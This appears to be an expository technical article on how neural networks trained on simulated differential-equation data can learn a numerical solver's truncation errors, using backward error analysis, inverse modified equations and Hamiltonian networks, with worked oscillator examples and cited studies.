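# Whether networks trained on simulated data learn the physical law or the numerical solver

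## Equations, solvers and the errors they leave in data

Physicists write most laws of motion, heat and flow as differential equations, which give the rate at which a system changes from its current state. Few of these equations have solutions that can be written as a formula, so scientists compute approximate solutions with solvers, programs that advance the system in finite time steps. Recently, researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the same systems, mostly for speed, and the solvers usually generate the training examples. Köhler (2026), in *From Numerical Simulators of PDEs to Neural Emulators and Back*, a doctoral thesis at the Technical University of Munich, contrasts this training data with that of image and language models, which people collected from the world.

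A network trained on simulated data learns from a program's approximation of a physical law. It may learn the law itself, the approximation with its errors, or a pattern that holds only in the simulated runs. A low error on more data of the same kind is consistent with all three outcomes. To see why, we need to look at what a solver does to an equation.

### From the law to the solver

The state of a system, y, is a list of numbers such as positions and velocities. The law has the form y′ = f(y), where y′ is the rate of change of y. *Examples and Numerical Experiments*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Hairer, Lubich and Wanner, treats f as a field of arrows that give the direction and speed of the solution through each state. The flow map, φₜ, takes each starting state to the one state reached by following these arrows exactly for a time t.

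A solver supplies a substitute for it, Φₕ, which covers only a short time h, the step size. The program applies Φₕ again and again. In the simplest solver, the explicit Euler method, the rule is

yₙ₊₁ = yₙ + h f(yₙ).

The program reads the arrow at the current state and moves along it in a straight line for a time h. True paths bend, so the line ends a little to one side of the true path, and this gap is the truncation error. Solvers differ in how quickly the error shrinks as h decreases. *Inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2020) defines a solver as having order p if Φₕ and φₕ differ by an amount of size hᵖ⁺¹ for small h. Reaching a fixed time takes a number of steps proportional to 1/h, so the accumulated error is of size hᵖ. Halving the step therefore roughly halves the final error for explicit Euler, which has order 1, and cuts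 it about sixteenfold for a fourth-order method.

When the state is a field, such as the temperature at every point of a metal bar, the law is a partial differential equation and the solver also needs a grid in space. The solver approximates slopes using differences between neighbouring grid points, which adds a second truncation error that depends on the grid spacing.

### The equation that the output follows

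The usual way to judge a solver is to measure how far its answer is from the true one. Backward error analysis instead looks for a different problem that the solver's answer solves exactly. *Implicit Gradient Regularization* (2020) traces the idea to Wilkinson's 1960 work on numerical linear algebra. For a differential equation, the different problem is another differential equation, called the modified equation, and the solver's error can be interpreted as a physical effect, such as an extra force or a shifted frequency.

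Finding the first correction takes two lines. *Backward Error Analysis*, a chapter of lecture notes from Utrecht University, starts from a guess of the form ỹ′ = f(ỹ) + h f₁(ỹ), with f₁ still unknown. A Taylor expansion of its exact solution over one step gives

ỹ + h f + h² [f₁ + ½ f′f] + terms of size h³,

where f′ is the matrix of derivatives of f. Euler's rule gives ỹ + h f and nothing more. The two agree up to h³ if the bracket vanishes, so f₁ = −½ f′f. Explicit Euler is thus a first-order method for the equation its user typed in and a second-order method for the modified one. The same matching of powers works for other solvers. With a method of order p, the first correction that survives is of size hᵖ, and the modified equation is f plus hᵖ times a function that depends on both the law and the solver.

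These small terms can change what kind of system the data describe. The Utrecht notes take y′ = y² with y(0) = 1, whose true solution goes to infinity at t = 1. Euler's method gives finite values at every step, however long the run. The modified equation, y′ = y² − h y³, explains why: it has a stable resting point at y = 1/h, which the law lacks. The notes also apply 200 Euler steps of size 0.1 to a frictionless pendulum released from rest 135 degrees from the bottom of its swing. The true solution swings back and forth forever, but the computed pendulum gains speed until it goes over the top. A dataset of such runs contains full rotations, which a frictionless pendulum released this way would never make. These rotations are solver artifacts, meaning features of the data that come from the program.

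*Computing with B-series* (2021) notes that the technique is called modified equation analysis when it is applied to partial differential equations. In these equations, the extra term often acts like stickiness in the fluid, an effect called numerical viscosity.

The modified equation's series of corrections in powers of h generally diverges, so one has to cut it off somewhere. Hairer, in *Challenges in Geometric Numerical Integration*, gives the standard result that, for smooth enough laws and a broad family of solvers, the best cut-off leaves a one-step gap between solver and modified equation that shrinks exponentially as h falls. For this to be useful, h times the fastest frequency in the system must be small. Hairer simulated 100 particles with a solver common in molecular dynamics, at a step where that product was about 1, and found the energy well preserved. Backward error analysis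 could not account for this, and he wrote that an explanation was still missing. Some simulated data therefore come from solvers run at step sizes for which nobody has a usable modified equation.

### An oscillator in full

A weight on a frictionless spring shows the whole thing in numbers. With mass and stiffness set to 1, position x and velocity y satisfy

x′ = y, y′ = −x.

The energy, ½(x² + y²), stays constant. On a plot of y against x, the state moves clockwise around a circle at one radian per unit of time, so the flow map over a time h is a rotation by h radians.

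Now solve it by explicit Euler with h = 0.1. From (1, 0) the program steps to (1, −0.1), whereas the true state is (0.9950, −0.0998). The new squared distance from the centre is

(x + hy)² + (y − hx)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²),

because the cross terms cancel. Every step multiplies the energy by 1.01, wherever on the plot the state lies. After 100 steps, about one and a half swings, the energy has grown by 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.70, and the swing is 1.64 times as wide as at the start. A finer step only slows the growth. In an example from Astrobytes' *The Failure of Naive Integration*, with h = 0.02, the energy of an oscillator still grows about 3.5-fold over ten periods.

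What law do these numbers follow? Applying f twice to the state (x, y) gives (−x, −y), so the correction h f₁ = −(h/2) f′f is an outward push of 0.05 times the state. The next term, which the Utrecht notes also derive, lowers the frequency by h²/3, to 0.9967. Since this equation is linear, one need not stop at two terms. *Modified equations and the Basel problem* (2015) uses simple exponential decay to show that a linear equation has a modified equation in closed form, and the same works here. Write the state as one complex number, z = x + iy. Euler multiplies z by 1 − ih at each step. An equation z′ = λz multiplies it by e^(λh) over the same time. Setting the two equal gives λ = ln(1 − ih)/h, whose real part is the growth rate and whose imaginary part, with its sign dropped, is the frequency:

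growth rate = ln(1 + h²)/(2h) ≈ 0.0498, frequency = arctan(h)/h ≈ 0.9967.

The data therefore follow

x′ = 0.0498x + 0.9967y, y′ = −0.9967x + 0.0498y,

and apart from rounding they follow it exactly. Eliminating y turns this into x″ ≈ 0.0995x′ − 0.9959x, the equation of a slightly softer spring with friction of the wrong sign. Somebody who received the table of numbers without its history, and fitted an equation to it with care, would report a spring that feeds energy into its own motion.

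A different solver would have led to a different conclusion from the same law. The implicit Euler method is also first-order, but it uses the derivative at the end of each step instead of the beginning. On the same oscillator with the same h, it divides the energy by 1.01 at each step, so the spring loses energy instead of gaining it. The data show the same frequency but a growth rate of −0.0498, which is what ordinary friction would produce.

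### Three things a network could have learned

Suppose someone trains a network on the explicit Euler data to predict the state one step later from the current state. Such a network is called a neural emulator because it replaces the solver. It may learn the law, and so rotate any state by 0.1 radian, or it may learn the solver's approximation, and so rotate the state by slightly less while moving it outwards by half a per cent.

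The remaining hypothesis is that the network learns a regularity of the dataset, which can happen even without truncation error. If a perfect solver generates the data and every run has the same swing, with x² + y² = 1, then y′ = −x(x² + y²) fits the data exactly as well as y′ = −x, because the bracket always equals 1. A network could learn either equation, but if the weight starts twice as far out, the first equation makes the pull four times too strong.

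Testing the network on new starting states from the same solver is enough to expose that mistake. Köhler calls success on this test state-space generalization and distinguishes it from solver generalization, which is agreement with a different solver for the same equation. He adds that people often confuse state-space generalization with accuracy over long runs, because a long run takes the network into states that were not in its training data. With the Euler oscillator, training runs of 100 steps from amplitude 1 reach amplitude 1.64, and a run of 200 steps reaches 2.70, so a network that fails at step 200 may have learned a poor rule or may be outside its training range.

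Held-out data from the same solver at the same h don't help show whether a network has learned the law or the solver's approximation. Each held-out example pairs a state with its Euler step, so the score measures agreement with Euler. A network that had learned the exact law would miss each target by about 0.5 per cent of the amplitude. Köhler puts the final accuracy of typical networks in this field at around one per cent, which is enough to hide this difference. Over 100 steps, the test favours a network that has copied the solver, because the exact network finishes about 39 per cent away from the test data while one that faithfully reproduces Euler's errors matches them. Köhler makes the general point that benchmarks whose training data and test references both come from one low-fidelity solver cannot distinguish a good emulator from one that reproduces numerical artifacts.

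A network whose error on the Euler data falls to a hundredth of a per cent must be closer to Euler's step than to the true rotation, but this does not show which equation it has learned. A model that contains the true law f and advances it by Euler steps of 0.1 produces the same numbers, from every starting state, as a model that contains the modified equation and advances it exactly. No amount of test data at h = 0.1 can therefore distinguish the two. They differ when the step is changed to 0.05, where the first model has a growth rate of about 0.025 and the second still has 0.0498.

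The difference between learning the solver and learning the law shrinks with the solver's truncation error. If the data had come from the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which evaluates f four times per step, the one-step error at h = 0.1 would be less than a ten-millionth of the amplitude. A network accurate to one per cent cannot resolve a difference that small in a single step, and for most purposes learning the solver would amount to learning the law. The distinction matters in practice when the solver is coarse, the run is long, or the network is very accurate.

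### Modelling choices and noise

Simulated data can also be wrong about the world for reasons other than solver error. Köhler separates the physical system (the equation, its constants and its boundary conditions) from the choices that define the solver, which are the numerical method, the grid and the time step. Leaving air resistance out of a pendulum simulation is a choice about the physical system. A perfect solver would then exactly solve an incomplete law, and a network that learned this solution would have learned the law in its data, even if a real pendulum moves differently.

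The data alone may not show which kind of error they contain. The Euler oscillator at h = 0.1 gives the same numbers as a perfectly solved oscillator with slight negative friction. Rerunning the simulation with a smaller step distinguishes the two, because friction in the model stays the same while the solver's contribution halves when h is halved. The two are harder to separate in larger simulations. Köhler warns that changing one physical constant, such as a fluid's viscosity, while keeping the time step and domain size fixed alters both the physics and the difficulty of the numerical problem.

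A network that minimises squared error tends towards the average of its targets, so random errors that scatter evenly around zero mostly cancel, given enough data. Truncation error does not cancel, because the same state produces the same error every time. The network can therefore learn this error as easily as it learns the physical law.

Errors from unconverged solves fall somewhere in between. Implicit methods find each new state by repeated approximation, stopping when the remaining mismatch falls below a tolerance (Köhler gives 10⁻⁵ as typical for single-precision arithmetic) or when they run out of iterations. The error left over depends on the starting guess and the number of iterations, and a smaller h need not reduce it. If both are fixed, the error is repeatable, so in principle a network could learn it too. Köhler and his collaborators have some evidence on how much this error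 matters when the iterative solver is part of the model during training. They began with very few iterations and added more only while that improved the network, which saved up to 86 per cent of the iterations with no loss of final accuracy. One reason Köhler gives is that the final accuracy of such networks is far coarser than the tolerance that counts as full convergence. The experiment tested only solvers inside the training loop, so it does not show that unconverged training data would be equally harmless.

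### Where solvers enter

Besides producing data, a solver can be part of the model. In a neural ODE, the network approximates the rate of change f, and a solver integrates its output to give predictions. The network can compensate for this solver's truncation error during training, and it then tends towards what Zhu and colleagues call the inverse modified equation. A solver usually also supplies the reference solution for testing the trained network.

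Köhler lists five roles for a solver. Three are the ones just given: source of the training data, component in the training loop, and reference for evaluation. The fourth is the baseline that a network has to beat on speed or accuracy, and a very coarse baseline makes the network look better than it is. The fifth is a classical method that the network's design resembles, even though no solver is run. This resemblance affects which rules the network learns easily. For example, a convolutional layer that combines each grid point with its two neighbours is, without its nonlinearity and constant offset, a finite-difference formula with adjustable coefficients. Plain transformers, the architecture behind language models, have no such classical counterpart, and Köhler lists no solver in this role for them.

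In the default experiment, one solver is the data source, the reference and the baseline. This overlap is easy to miss when the data come as a finished download. Köhler's example is PDEBench, a published benchmark that does not let users configure the solver that generated its data. Without a separate reference, users cannot check whether a network with a good score has merely reproduced that solver's errors. Köhler would prefer benchmarks to supply the generator along with the data, since simulated data, at least for standard equations, are easy to regenerate with a finer step or another method.

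## Neural differential equations that fit their own time step

The simulated oscillator in the previous section gained energy because explicit Euler generated the data. A similar error can appear even with exact data when the solver is part of the model, as in a neural ODE. Training compares only the model's predictions with the data, so the network can learn a wrong rate of change if the solver's error cancels the network's.

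### An Euler model of a frictionless spring

The oscillator x′ = y, y′ = −x has state s = (x, y) and obeys the law s′ = As, where A is the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Sampling its exact states every h = 0.1 gives a sequence with sₙ₊₁ = exp(Ah) sₙ, where the matrix exponential exp(Ah) is the rotation by 0.1 radian.

The simplest model has a matrix W of four adjustable numbers in place of A, and advances the state by one explicit Euler step of 0.1. Its prediction is (I + hW)s, where I is the identity matrix. The training error is zero when I + hW equals exp(Ah), which gives

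W = (exp(Ah) − I)/h.

This differs from A. Its diagonal entries are (cos h − 1)/h, and with h = 0.1 the learned equation is

x′ = −0.0500x + 0.9983y, y′ = −0.9983x − 0.0500y.

The diagonal terms act as friction, which the real spring doesn't have. If we integrate this equation with very small steps, the amplitude of a swing shrinks from 1 to 0.37 by t = 20, a little over three periods. With Euler steps of 0.1, the same equation reproduces the exact data for any length of time, because the Euler method's tendency to enlarge the swing cancels the learned friction at every step.

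More data or a larger network would not help the model learn the true law, because the true matrix A has a higher training error than W. An optimiser that started at A would move away from it.

Terakawa, Matsubara and Yaguchi (2021), in *An Error Analysis Framework for Neural Network Modeling of Dynamical Systems*, point out that this does not matter to someone who only wants predictions at the training step. It matters when the learned equation becomes part of a larger simulation with its own time step, when the user gives it to a solver that adjusts its step, or when someone interprets the equation as a physical law.

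### The inverse modified equation

The calculation for the spring has a general form, which Zhu and colleagues introduced in their 2020 preprint. The inverse modified equation, f_h, is what one would have to give the solver so that its output is exact. To find it for explicit Euler, set the Euler step s + h f_h(s) equal to the Taylor expansion of the true solution over one step, then divide by h:

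f_h = f + (h/2) f′f + (h²/6)[f″(f, f) + f′f′f] + …

Here f″(f, f) means the second derivatives of f applied to f twice. The first correction is the one in Euler's modified equation with the opposite sign, so an Euler model has spurious friction where Euler data have spurious growth. For the spring, f′f = −s, and the friction is h/2.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *On Numerical Integration in Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, proved that training leads towards f_h. They bounded the gap between the learned rate of change and a suitably truncated f_h by two terms. One shrinks faster than any power of h, and the other is proportional to the learning loss, defined as the largest mismatch between the model's predictions and the true flow across both training and unseen states. Their bound on the gap between the learned rate and the true law f also includes the learning loss, but its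 other term is of size hᵖ for a solver of order p. Once the loss is small enough, the network is therefore closer to f_h than to f.

They tested this on a pendulum by training networks at several step sizes and measuring how the error in the learned rate of change grew with h. The fitted exponents were 1.01 for Euler and 1.97 for the explicit midpoint rule, a second-order method, against predictions of 1 and 2. In half of these runs, they kept the data spacing at 0.12 and had the model take more solver steps between samples, which also reduced the error. For the spring, taking ten Euler steps of 0.01 between samples would cut the spurious friction from 0.05 to 0.005. *Error analysis based on inverse modified differential equations for discovery of dynamics* (Zhu, Wu and Tang, 2022) extended the same kind of bound to linear multistep methods, which combine several earlier states in each step.

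With RK4, the classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, the error nearly disappears. Write the spring as a single complex equation z′ = λz with λ = −i, as before, and let the model learn z′ = αz. Terakawa and colleagues show that a perfect fit through RK4 requires

1 + hα + (hα)²/2 + (hα)³/6 + (hα)⁴/24 = e^(hλ).

The left side is the series for e^(hα) cut off after the fourth power. The first missing term has size h⁵/120, and dividing by h gives the error in α, about 8 × 10⁻⁷ at h = 0.1.

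RK4 does worse when the samples are far apart. Terakawa and colleagues trained an RK4-based network on 10,000 exact pairs from an oscillator that turns 1.5 radians between samples, which is about four samples per cycle. The learned motion had nearly the right frequency, but its amplitude grew, as their equation predicted. Solving that equation for this case gives a growth rate of about 0.06 per step, enough to nearly double the amplitude in eleven steps.

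These results all assume that training finds the solution near the true law, but other solutions may exist. For the midpoint rule, the matching condition is a quadratic with two roots. For the spring with h = 0.1, one root has the correct frequency to within 0.2 per cent, while the other describes motion that decays at a rate of 20 per unit of time. Both fit the data perfectly when the model takes midpoint steps of 0.1. Even a perfect solver would leave some ambiguity, because a spring that makes one extra full turn between samples, at a frequency of 63.8, gives the same data as one with frequency 1. Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming smooth, bounded rates of change. They conjecture that ordinary training favours the smooth solution without an added constraint, and their networks did follow the predicted equation when trained this way. The theory also requires a fixed step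 size, so it does not cover the adaptive solvers that many neural ODEs use.

### Four pairings of data and solver

The data can come from explicit Euler or the exact solution, and the model can contain explicit Euler or a solver accurate enough to count as exact. The table below shows the results for the spring when every step and sampling interval is 0.1 and training reaches zero error. The last column is the width of the swing at t = 20 when we integrate the learned equation in small steps, starting from width 1.

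| Data | Solver in the model | Learned matrix | Growth rate | Frequency | Swing at t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Accurate | A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Exact | Euler | (exp(Ah) − I)/h | −0.0500 | 0.9983 | 0.37 |
| Euler | Euler | A | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Euler | Accurate | ln(I + hA)/h | +0.0498 | 0.9967 | 2.70 |

All four models have zero error on held-out data from their own source. Two of them learn the true law, including one trained on inaccurate Euler data. That model also uses an Euler step, so a perfect fit requires I + hW = I + hA. This gives W = A, and the two truncation errors cancel exactly. The model predicts a spiral when run with the solver used in training, and a circle when run with a more accurate one.

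The errors cancel only if the two solvers use the same rule and the same step, but datasets often store only some of the solver's steps. If Euler's method had generated the data with steps of 0.01 and saved every tenth state, an Euler model with a step of 0.1 would learn a friction of 0.045, nearly as much as it would learn from exact data. Using an accurate solver in the model is generally safer, but the learned equation is still only as good as the data.

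### Changing the solver after training

If a model has learned a real differential equation, a more accurate solver should not make its predictions worse. Ott, Hennig and colleagues (2020) tested this in *When are Neural ODE Solutions Proper ODEs?* They trained neural ODEs with a fixed step, then replaced the solver or changed the step to between half and twice its training value, and measured the accuracy.

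The tasks were classification problems. In one, a particle slides with friction through a landscape with three valleys, and the model predicts where it comes to rest from its starting position and velocity. The others used a set of nested spheres and two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each dataset had a critical step size. Models trained with smaller steps kept their accuracy under any solver at least as precise as the original, while models trained with larger steps lost accuracy when switched to a more precise solver. The critical step size was larger for RK4 than for Euler.

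Ott and colleagues could also see the failure directly on the particle task. Two solutions of an equation of the form y′ = f(y) can never cross, because each state has only one direction of travel. The computed paths did not cross with a training step of 1/256, but they did with a step of 1/8. Accuracy at the training step did not clearly depend on the step's size, so ordinary testing would not have exposed the problem. Ott and colleagues proposed comparing the model's own solver with a better one every 50 training iterations and reducing the step if accuracy drops.

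Classification is a forgiving measure because a path can be somewhat wrong and still end in the right class. *Learning Continuous Models for Continuous Physics* (Krishnapriyan, Queiruga and colleagues, 2022) develops a stricter version for physical predictions, called the convergence test. A model trained at step Δt first predicts a held-out trajectory at that step to give a baseline error. It then predicts the same trajectory at a range of other steps h, spaced 10 per cent apart on both sides of Δt. Each prediction is compared with the data at the times they share. The model passes if, for every h below Δt, the error stays within a chosen tolerance of the baseline. For a conventional solver with the correct equation, the error would fall as h shrinks until rounding error dominates. A learned equation also has training error, so the test requires only that the error level off.

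Their first example was the oscillator, with exact data at Δt = 0.1 and a linear model of four parameters. The Euler model had a very low error at h = 0.1 and a much higher error at smaller and larger steps. The friction derived above explains this dip. With Euler steps of size h, the learned friction of 0.05 opposes an outward push of h/2, so the swing grows at a net rate of about (h − 0.1)/2. It therefore shrinks at smaller steps, grows at larger ones, and stays constant only at the training step. The RK4 model passed, with its error levelling off as h decreased.

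They found the same division in four other systems:

- a pendulum with large swings
- the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey
- the pendulum again in x and y coordinates, which is stiff, meaning that standard solvers need very small steps
- a flow of two counter-rotating vortices, which the model first compressed to five numbers

In each case, the Euler-based network did well only at its training step, while the RK4-based network passed. On the vortex flow, with training snapshots 0.5 apart, the RK4 network also produced good flow fields at steps of 0.25 and 0.8, where the Euler network's were poor and grainy. A separate pendulum experiment tested both networks on new starting angles, with steps a hundred times finer than in training. The RK4 network's predictions stayed close to the true curves, while the Euler network's soon diverged from them.

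Irregular sampling does not fix the problem. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained pendulum models on data with random timing errors and missing samples, and gave the solver the true interval between samples. The Euler network still failed, and its error dipped at the average interval.

Using RK4 does not guarantee that a model will pass either. On the oscillator, the midpoint model passed at Δt = 0.01 but failed at 0.2, and the RK4 model failed at 0.5.

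### Equation discovery without a network

The same thing happens without a neural network. SINDy (sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics) fits the rate of change with a few terms from a library of candidates such as x, y and x². It never runs a solver during fitting, but it usually estimates the rates it fits from differences between samples. The simplest estimate is (xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)/Δt, and setting this equal to the fitted rate gives Euler's rule, rearranged.

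Krishnapriyan and colleagues applied their test to SINDy on the oscillator and the pendulum. Models fitted with this first-order difference failed, with the same sharp dip at the training interval, while those fitted with a fourth-order formula that uses neighbouring points on both sides passed. On exact oscillator data at Δt = 0.1, the first-order fit is the same as the Euler model's, with a friction term of −0.05x in x′. A sparsity threshold above 0.05 would delete this term, and the user would get a frictionless spring even though the derivative estimate was inaccurate. A fourth-order difference gives no friction and a frequency correct to within a few parts per million.

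SINDy produces a formula for people to read, so an error of this kind is more likely to become a claim about the world. In an experiment on a real spring, a friction term proportional to the sampling interval would look plausible.

### Passing with the wrong law

The convergence test compares two errors, so its result depends on how well the model was trained. Krishnapriyan and colleagues worked out both errors for the equation x′ = λx. At the training step Δt, the truncation error cancels and the remaining error is proportional to ε, the inaccuracy left by imperfect training. As the step size h goes to zero, the error tends to a value bounded by a multiple of ε plus a term of size Δtᵖ. The difference between the two errors is an estimate of how much the training solver has distorted the equation.

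A perfectly trained model with any of their solvers would therefore fail, because its baseline error would be zero. RK4 models pass when their training error is large enough to hide the distortion. In the four-parameter oscillator model that failed at Δt = 0.5, a perfect fit through RK4 would put the learned rate within 0.1% of the true rate, yet a badly trained Euler model with a much larger error could pass. The size of the limiting error is more informative than whether a model passes or fails.

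The criterion has a more basic limitation with Euler data. An accurate model trained on these data learns the modified equation, with its growth rate of 0.0498, and passes easily because this is a differential equation that gives the same motion at every small step. If the model were checked against the exact solution instead of the Euler data, its error would be large but about the same at every h, so it would still pass.

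The Euler model trained on Euler data has the opposite problem. It has learned the true law, but as its step shrinks, its predictions approach the true circle and move away from the spiralling test data. It therefore fails the convergence test, though it would pass against the exact solution. So the test rejects the correct equation and accepts the wrong one when the test data come from the same coarse solver as the training data.

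Krishnapriyan and colleagues write that passing their test shows that a model has learned some continuous dynamics behind the data, but not necessarily the true dynamics. Their data were close to exact, because most came from analytic solutions and the Lotka–Volterra data came from RK4 with steps a thousand times smaller than the sampling interval. With such data, passing with a low error is good evidence that the model has learned the law, at least over the states tested. They also restricted the test to systems that are neither chaotic nor extremely stiff.

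In the true equations for the particle task, each valley is a sink where motion stops. Ott and colleagues found no such sinks in their trained model, which just pushed the three classes towards different regions. Many different equations can give the right class labels, so accuracy on this task is weak evidence that a model has learned the forces on the particle.

### When a change of step is safe

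*Artifacts of Numerical Integration in Learning Dynamical Systems* (2025) connects these errors to the stability region, a standard idea in numerical analysis. For the equation z′ = λz, each solver multiplies the state at every step by a fixed factor that depends only on λh, the product of λ and the time step h. The stability region is the set of products for which this factor has size at most 1, so that the numerical solution does not grow. If the exact data do not grow and the model fits them perfectly, the learned product must lie inside the region, even if the true product does not.

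For explicit Euler the factor is 1 + λh, and the region is a disc of radius 1 centred at −1 in the complex plane. Frictionless motion has a factor of size 1, so the learned product falls on the edge of the disc. The edge touches the line of zero friction only at the origin, so an Euler model has to learn some friction for any oscillation sampled more than once per cycle. For implicit Euler the region is everything outside a disc centred at +1, and the error is reversed. On the spring at h = 0.1, the model would learn a growth rate of +0.05. For the implicit midpoint rule, the boundary of the region is the line of zero friction. A model built on this rule learns a frictionless spring with a frequency 0.08 per cent too high, a kind of error that matters for networks designed to conserve energy.

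The errors can be much larger than in the spring example. The 2025 paper tracks the learned value for a damped oscillation with decay rate 1 and frequency 4π, about 12.6, as the step shrinks from 0.2 to zero. For explicit Euler, the formula for a perfect fit gives a decay rate of 8.3 and a frequency of 2.4 at h = 0.2. At h = 0.02 the frequency is 12.2, close to the true value, but the decay rate is still 2.5. With all four solvers in the paper, the learned value converges to the true one as the step approaches zero. The paper also shows that additional trajectories can reduce the effect of noise in the data, but they do not reduce the bias from the solver.

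Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, extend the stability constraint to nonlinear systems, where it applies to the eigenvalues of the learned rate's derivative matrix. They also find that training on very long predictions can make the problem worse. In the linear case, as the prediction length goes to infinity, the training loss becomes the same for all values inside the stability region, so a range of wrong equations fit equally well.

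Their remedy, Velocity Matching, trains the network without a solver. It joins successive samples with straight lines, picks random points along each line, and trains the network to output the line's slope there. An Euler model trained one step at a time fits the same slopes, but only at the start of each line, where the slope is a biased estimate of the rate of change. Spreading the points along the line removes most of this bias. Farenga and Manzoni prove that the approximation error in the training objective falls from order Δt to order Δt². In their experiments, models trained with Velocity Matching kept their accuracy when run with other solvers and step sizes, while models trained through a solver lost accuracy when either changed. Velocity Matching's errors were also more than ten times smaller after the same number of training iterations.

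For the spring, Velocity Matching is more accurate than the general theory guarantees. With exact samples spread evenly around the circle at h = 0.1, its best linear fit has no friction and a frequency correct to within a millionth. The same method gives a growth rate of 0.0498 when the data come from explicit Euler.

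## Hamiltonian networks that learn a shifted energy

The Euler model of the spring learned friction that the real spring doesn't have. One way to prevent this is to use a network that can represent only frictionless motion. The solver's error then changes the energy function the network learns instead of adding friction.

### Hamiltonians and the networks that learn them

A Hamiltonian, H, is a function that gives a system's total energy from its positions q and momenta p. It also determines the motion, through Hamilton's equations:

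q′ = ∂H/∂p, p′ = −∂H/∂q.

For a spring with unit mass and stiffness, momentum equals velocity and H = ½(p² + q²). The equations then give q′ = p and p′ = −q, which describe the same oscillator as in the previous sections, using different symbols.

The minus sign in Hamilton's equations keeps H constant. The rate of change of H is (∂H/∂q)q′ + (∂H/∂p)p′, and substituting those equations gives two equal products with opposite signs. They cancel for any smooth function H, whether or not it is the energy of a real system.

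*Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski, 2019) used this to build conservation into a network. The network takes q and p and outputs a single number, H. Automatic differentiation gives the slopes of H, Hamilton's equations turn these into rates of change for q and p, and training compares those rates with the ones in the data. On a frictionless spring, an ordinary network's predicted path spiralled inwards because of the network's errors. The Hamiltonian network kept exactly constant a quantity that Greydanus and colleagues call analogous to the total energy.

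### The energy that a symplectic solver conserves

Explicit Euler makes the spring gain energy, but a small change to the method stops this. The changed method updates the momentum first, then uses the new momentum to update the position.

p̄ = p − hq, q̄ = q + hp̄

This is the symplectic Euler method. For a system with one position q and one momentum p, a solver is symplectic if it preserves the area of every patch of states in the (q, p) plane, as the exact flow map does. Explicit Euler multiplies that area by 1 + h² at each step.

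Multiplying out the new rule gives

p̄² + q̄² − hp̄q̄ = p² + q² − hpq.

The solver therefore conserves p² + q² − hpq exactly, apart from rounding, rather than p² + q². Half of this quantity is the true energy minus (h/2)pq, an example of a modified or shadow Hamiltonian. The computed states lie on a tilted ellipse instead of a circle. With h = 0.1 and a start at q = 1, p = 0, the true energy oscillates between about 0.476 and 0.526 for as long as the program runs.

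Every symplectic solver has a shifted energy like this, because its modified equation is also Hamiltonian. Offen and Ober-Blöbaum (2021), in *Symplectic integration of learned Hamiltonian systems*, give the series for symplectic Euler, which begins

H̃ = H − (h/2)(∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + terms of size h².

As long as the motion stays in a bounded region, the error in the true energy stays within a band of width hᵖ for exponentially long times. Here p is the order of the solver. With most other solvers, the error grows in proportion to time.

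### What a network learns through the solver

Now suppose a Hamiltonian network has exact data from the spring and makes its predictions by symplectic Euler steps of 0.1. A perfect fit requires these steps to equal the exact rotation, which gives

H̄ = (tan h/h) · ½(p² + q²) + ((1/cos h − 1)/h) pq ≈ 0.5017(p² + q²) + 0.0502pq.

To first order in h, H̄ is the true energy plus (h/2)pq. The added term is the solver's shift with the opposite sign, and H̄ is the Hamiltonian of the inverse modified equation.

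If we integrate the learned equation with the training solver and the training step size, the predicted states stay on the true circle, so the true energy is constant while the learned function H̄ varies by about 5 per cent either way. If we use very small steps instead, H̄ stays constant and the true energy varies by 5 per cent. The frequency is then 0.2 per cent too high and the swing 0.1 per cent too wide, and neither error grows. These errors are much harder to notice than the friction in the Euler model.

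Zhu, Jin and Tang (2020), in *Deep Hamiltonian networks based on symplectic integrators*, found the shift in a trained network. They took 4,000 random states of a pendulum with energy ½p² − cos q, paired each with its exact state 0.1 later, and trained a Hamiltonian network through symplectic Euler. The theory predicts that the network will learn the true energy plus (h/2)p sin q, followed by smaller terms. They then measured how well several energy functions fitted the test data when put through the same solver:

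| Energy function | Test loss |
|---|---|
| True energy | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| True energy with the first correction | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Trained network | 3.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| True energy with two corrections | 9.1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The true energy's loss was about 3,000 times the network's. When Zhu and colleagues followed the learned equation for ten units of time, its path matched the shifted pendulum's path, not the real pendulum's.

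They also proved that for any symplectic solver, some Hamiltonian fits exact data perfectly, at least as a formal series in h. There is no such guarantee for other solvers. With explicit Euler, for example, fitting the spring data perfectly requires friction, which no Hamiltonian can supply. If the Euler steps are 0.1 and the samples are spread evenly around the circle, the best fit a Hamiltonian network can learn is 0.9983 times the true energy. This is nearly the right law, but the energy of its predictions still grows by a factor of 2.7 in 100 steps. An unrestricted network can learn the friction, so it would predict the data perfectly.

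### A learned Hamiltonian that outperformed the true one

*Symplectic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) had already shown this difference in experiments. It uses two networks, one for the kinetic energy K(p) and one for the potential energy V(q), and adds their outputs to get the Hamiltonian. The leapfrog method, a second-order symplectic solver, then computes predictions from the Hamiltonian by updating the momentum for half a step, the position for a full step and the momentum for another half. Training compares the predictions with the data over several consecutive steps, which helps when the measurements are noisy.

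The first experiment used noiseless data from a chain of 20 masses joined by springs. A Hamiltonian network trained and run with explicit Euler soon left the true path, while an unrestricted network with the same solver gave reasonable predictions. The same Hamiltonian network's predictions stayed stable for longer when it was run with leapfrog, and they improved substantially when it was also trained with leapfrog. With noisy data, training over nine steps instead of one reduced the leapfrog network's mean error from 3.36 to 2.37.

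Chen and colleagues next studied three bodies attracting one another by gravity, whose motion is chaotic. They generated the data with an accurate adaptive solver and kept only the states one unit of time apart. They chose this large interval so that they could compare the networks with the true equations solved by leapfrog at the same step. The table gives the mean prediction errors for the networks trained over several steps and for the true equations.

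| Model | Solver in training | Solver in testing | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian network | Leapfrog | Leapfrog | 0.26 |
| True equations | None | Leapfrog | 0.47 |
| Unrestricted network | Leapfrog | Leapfrog | 0.49 |
| Unrestricted network | Euler | Euler | 0.51 |
| Hamiltonian network | Euler | Euler | 0.79 |
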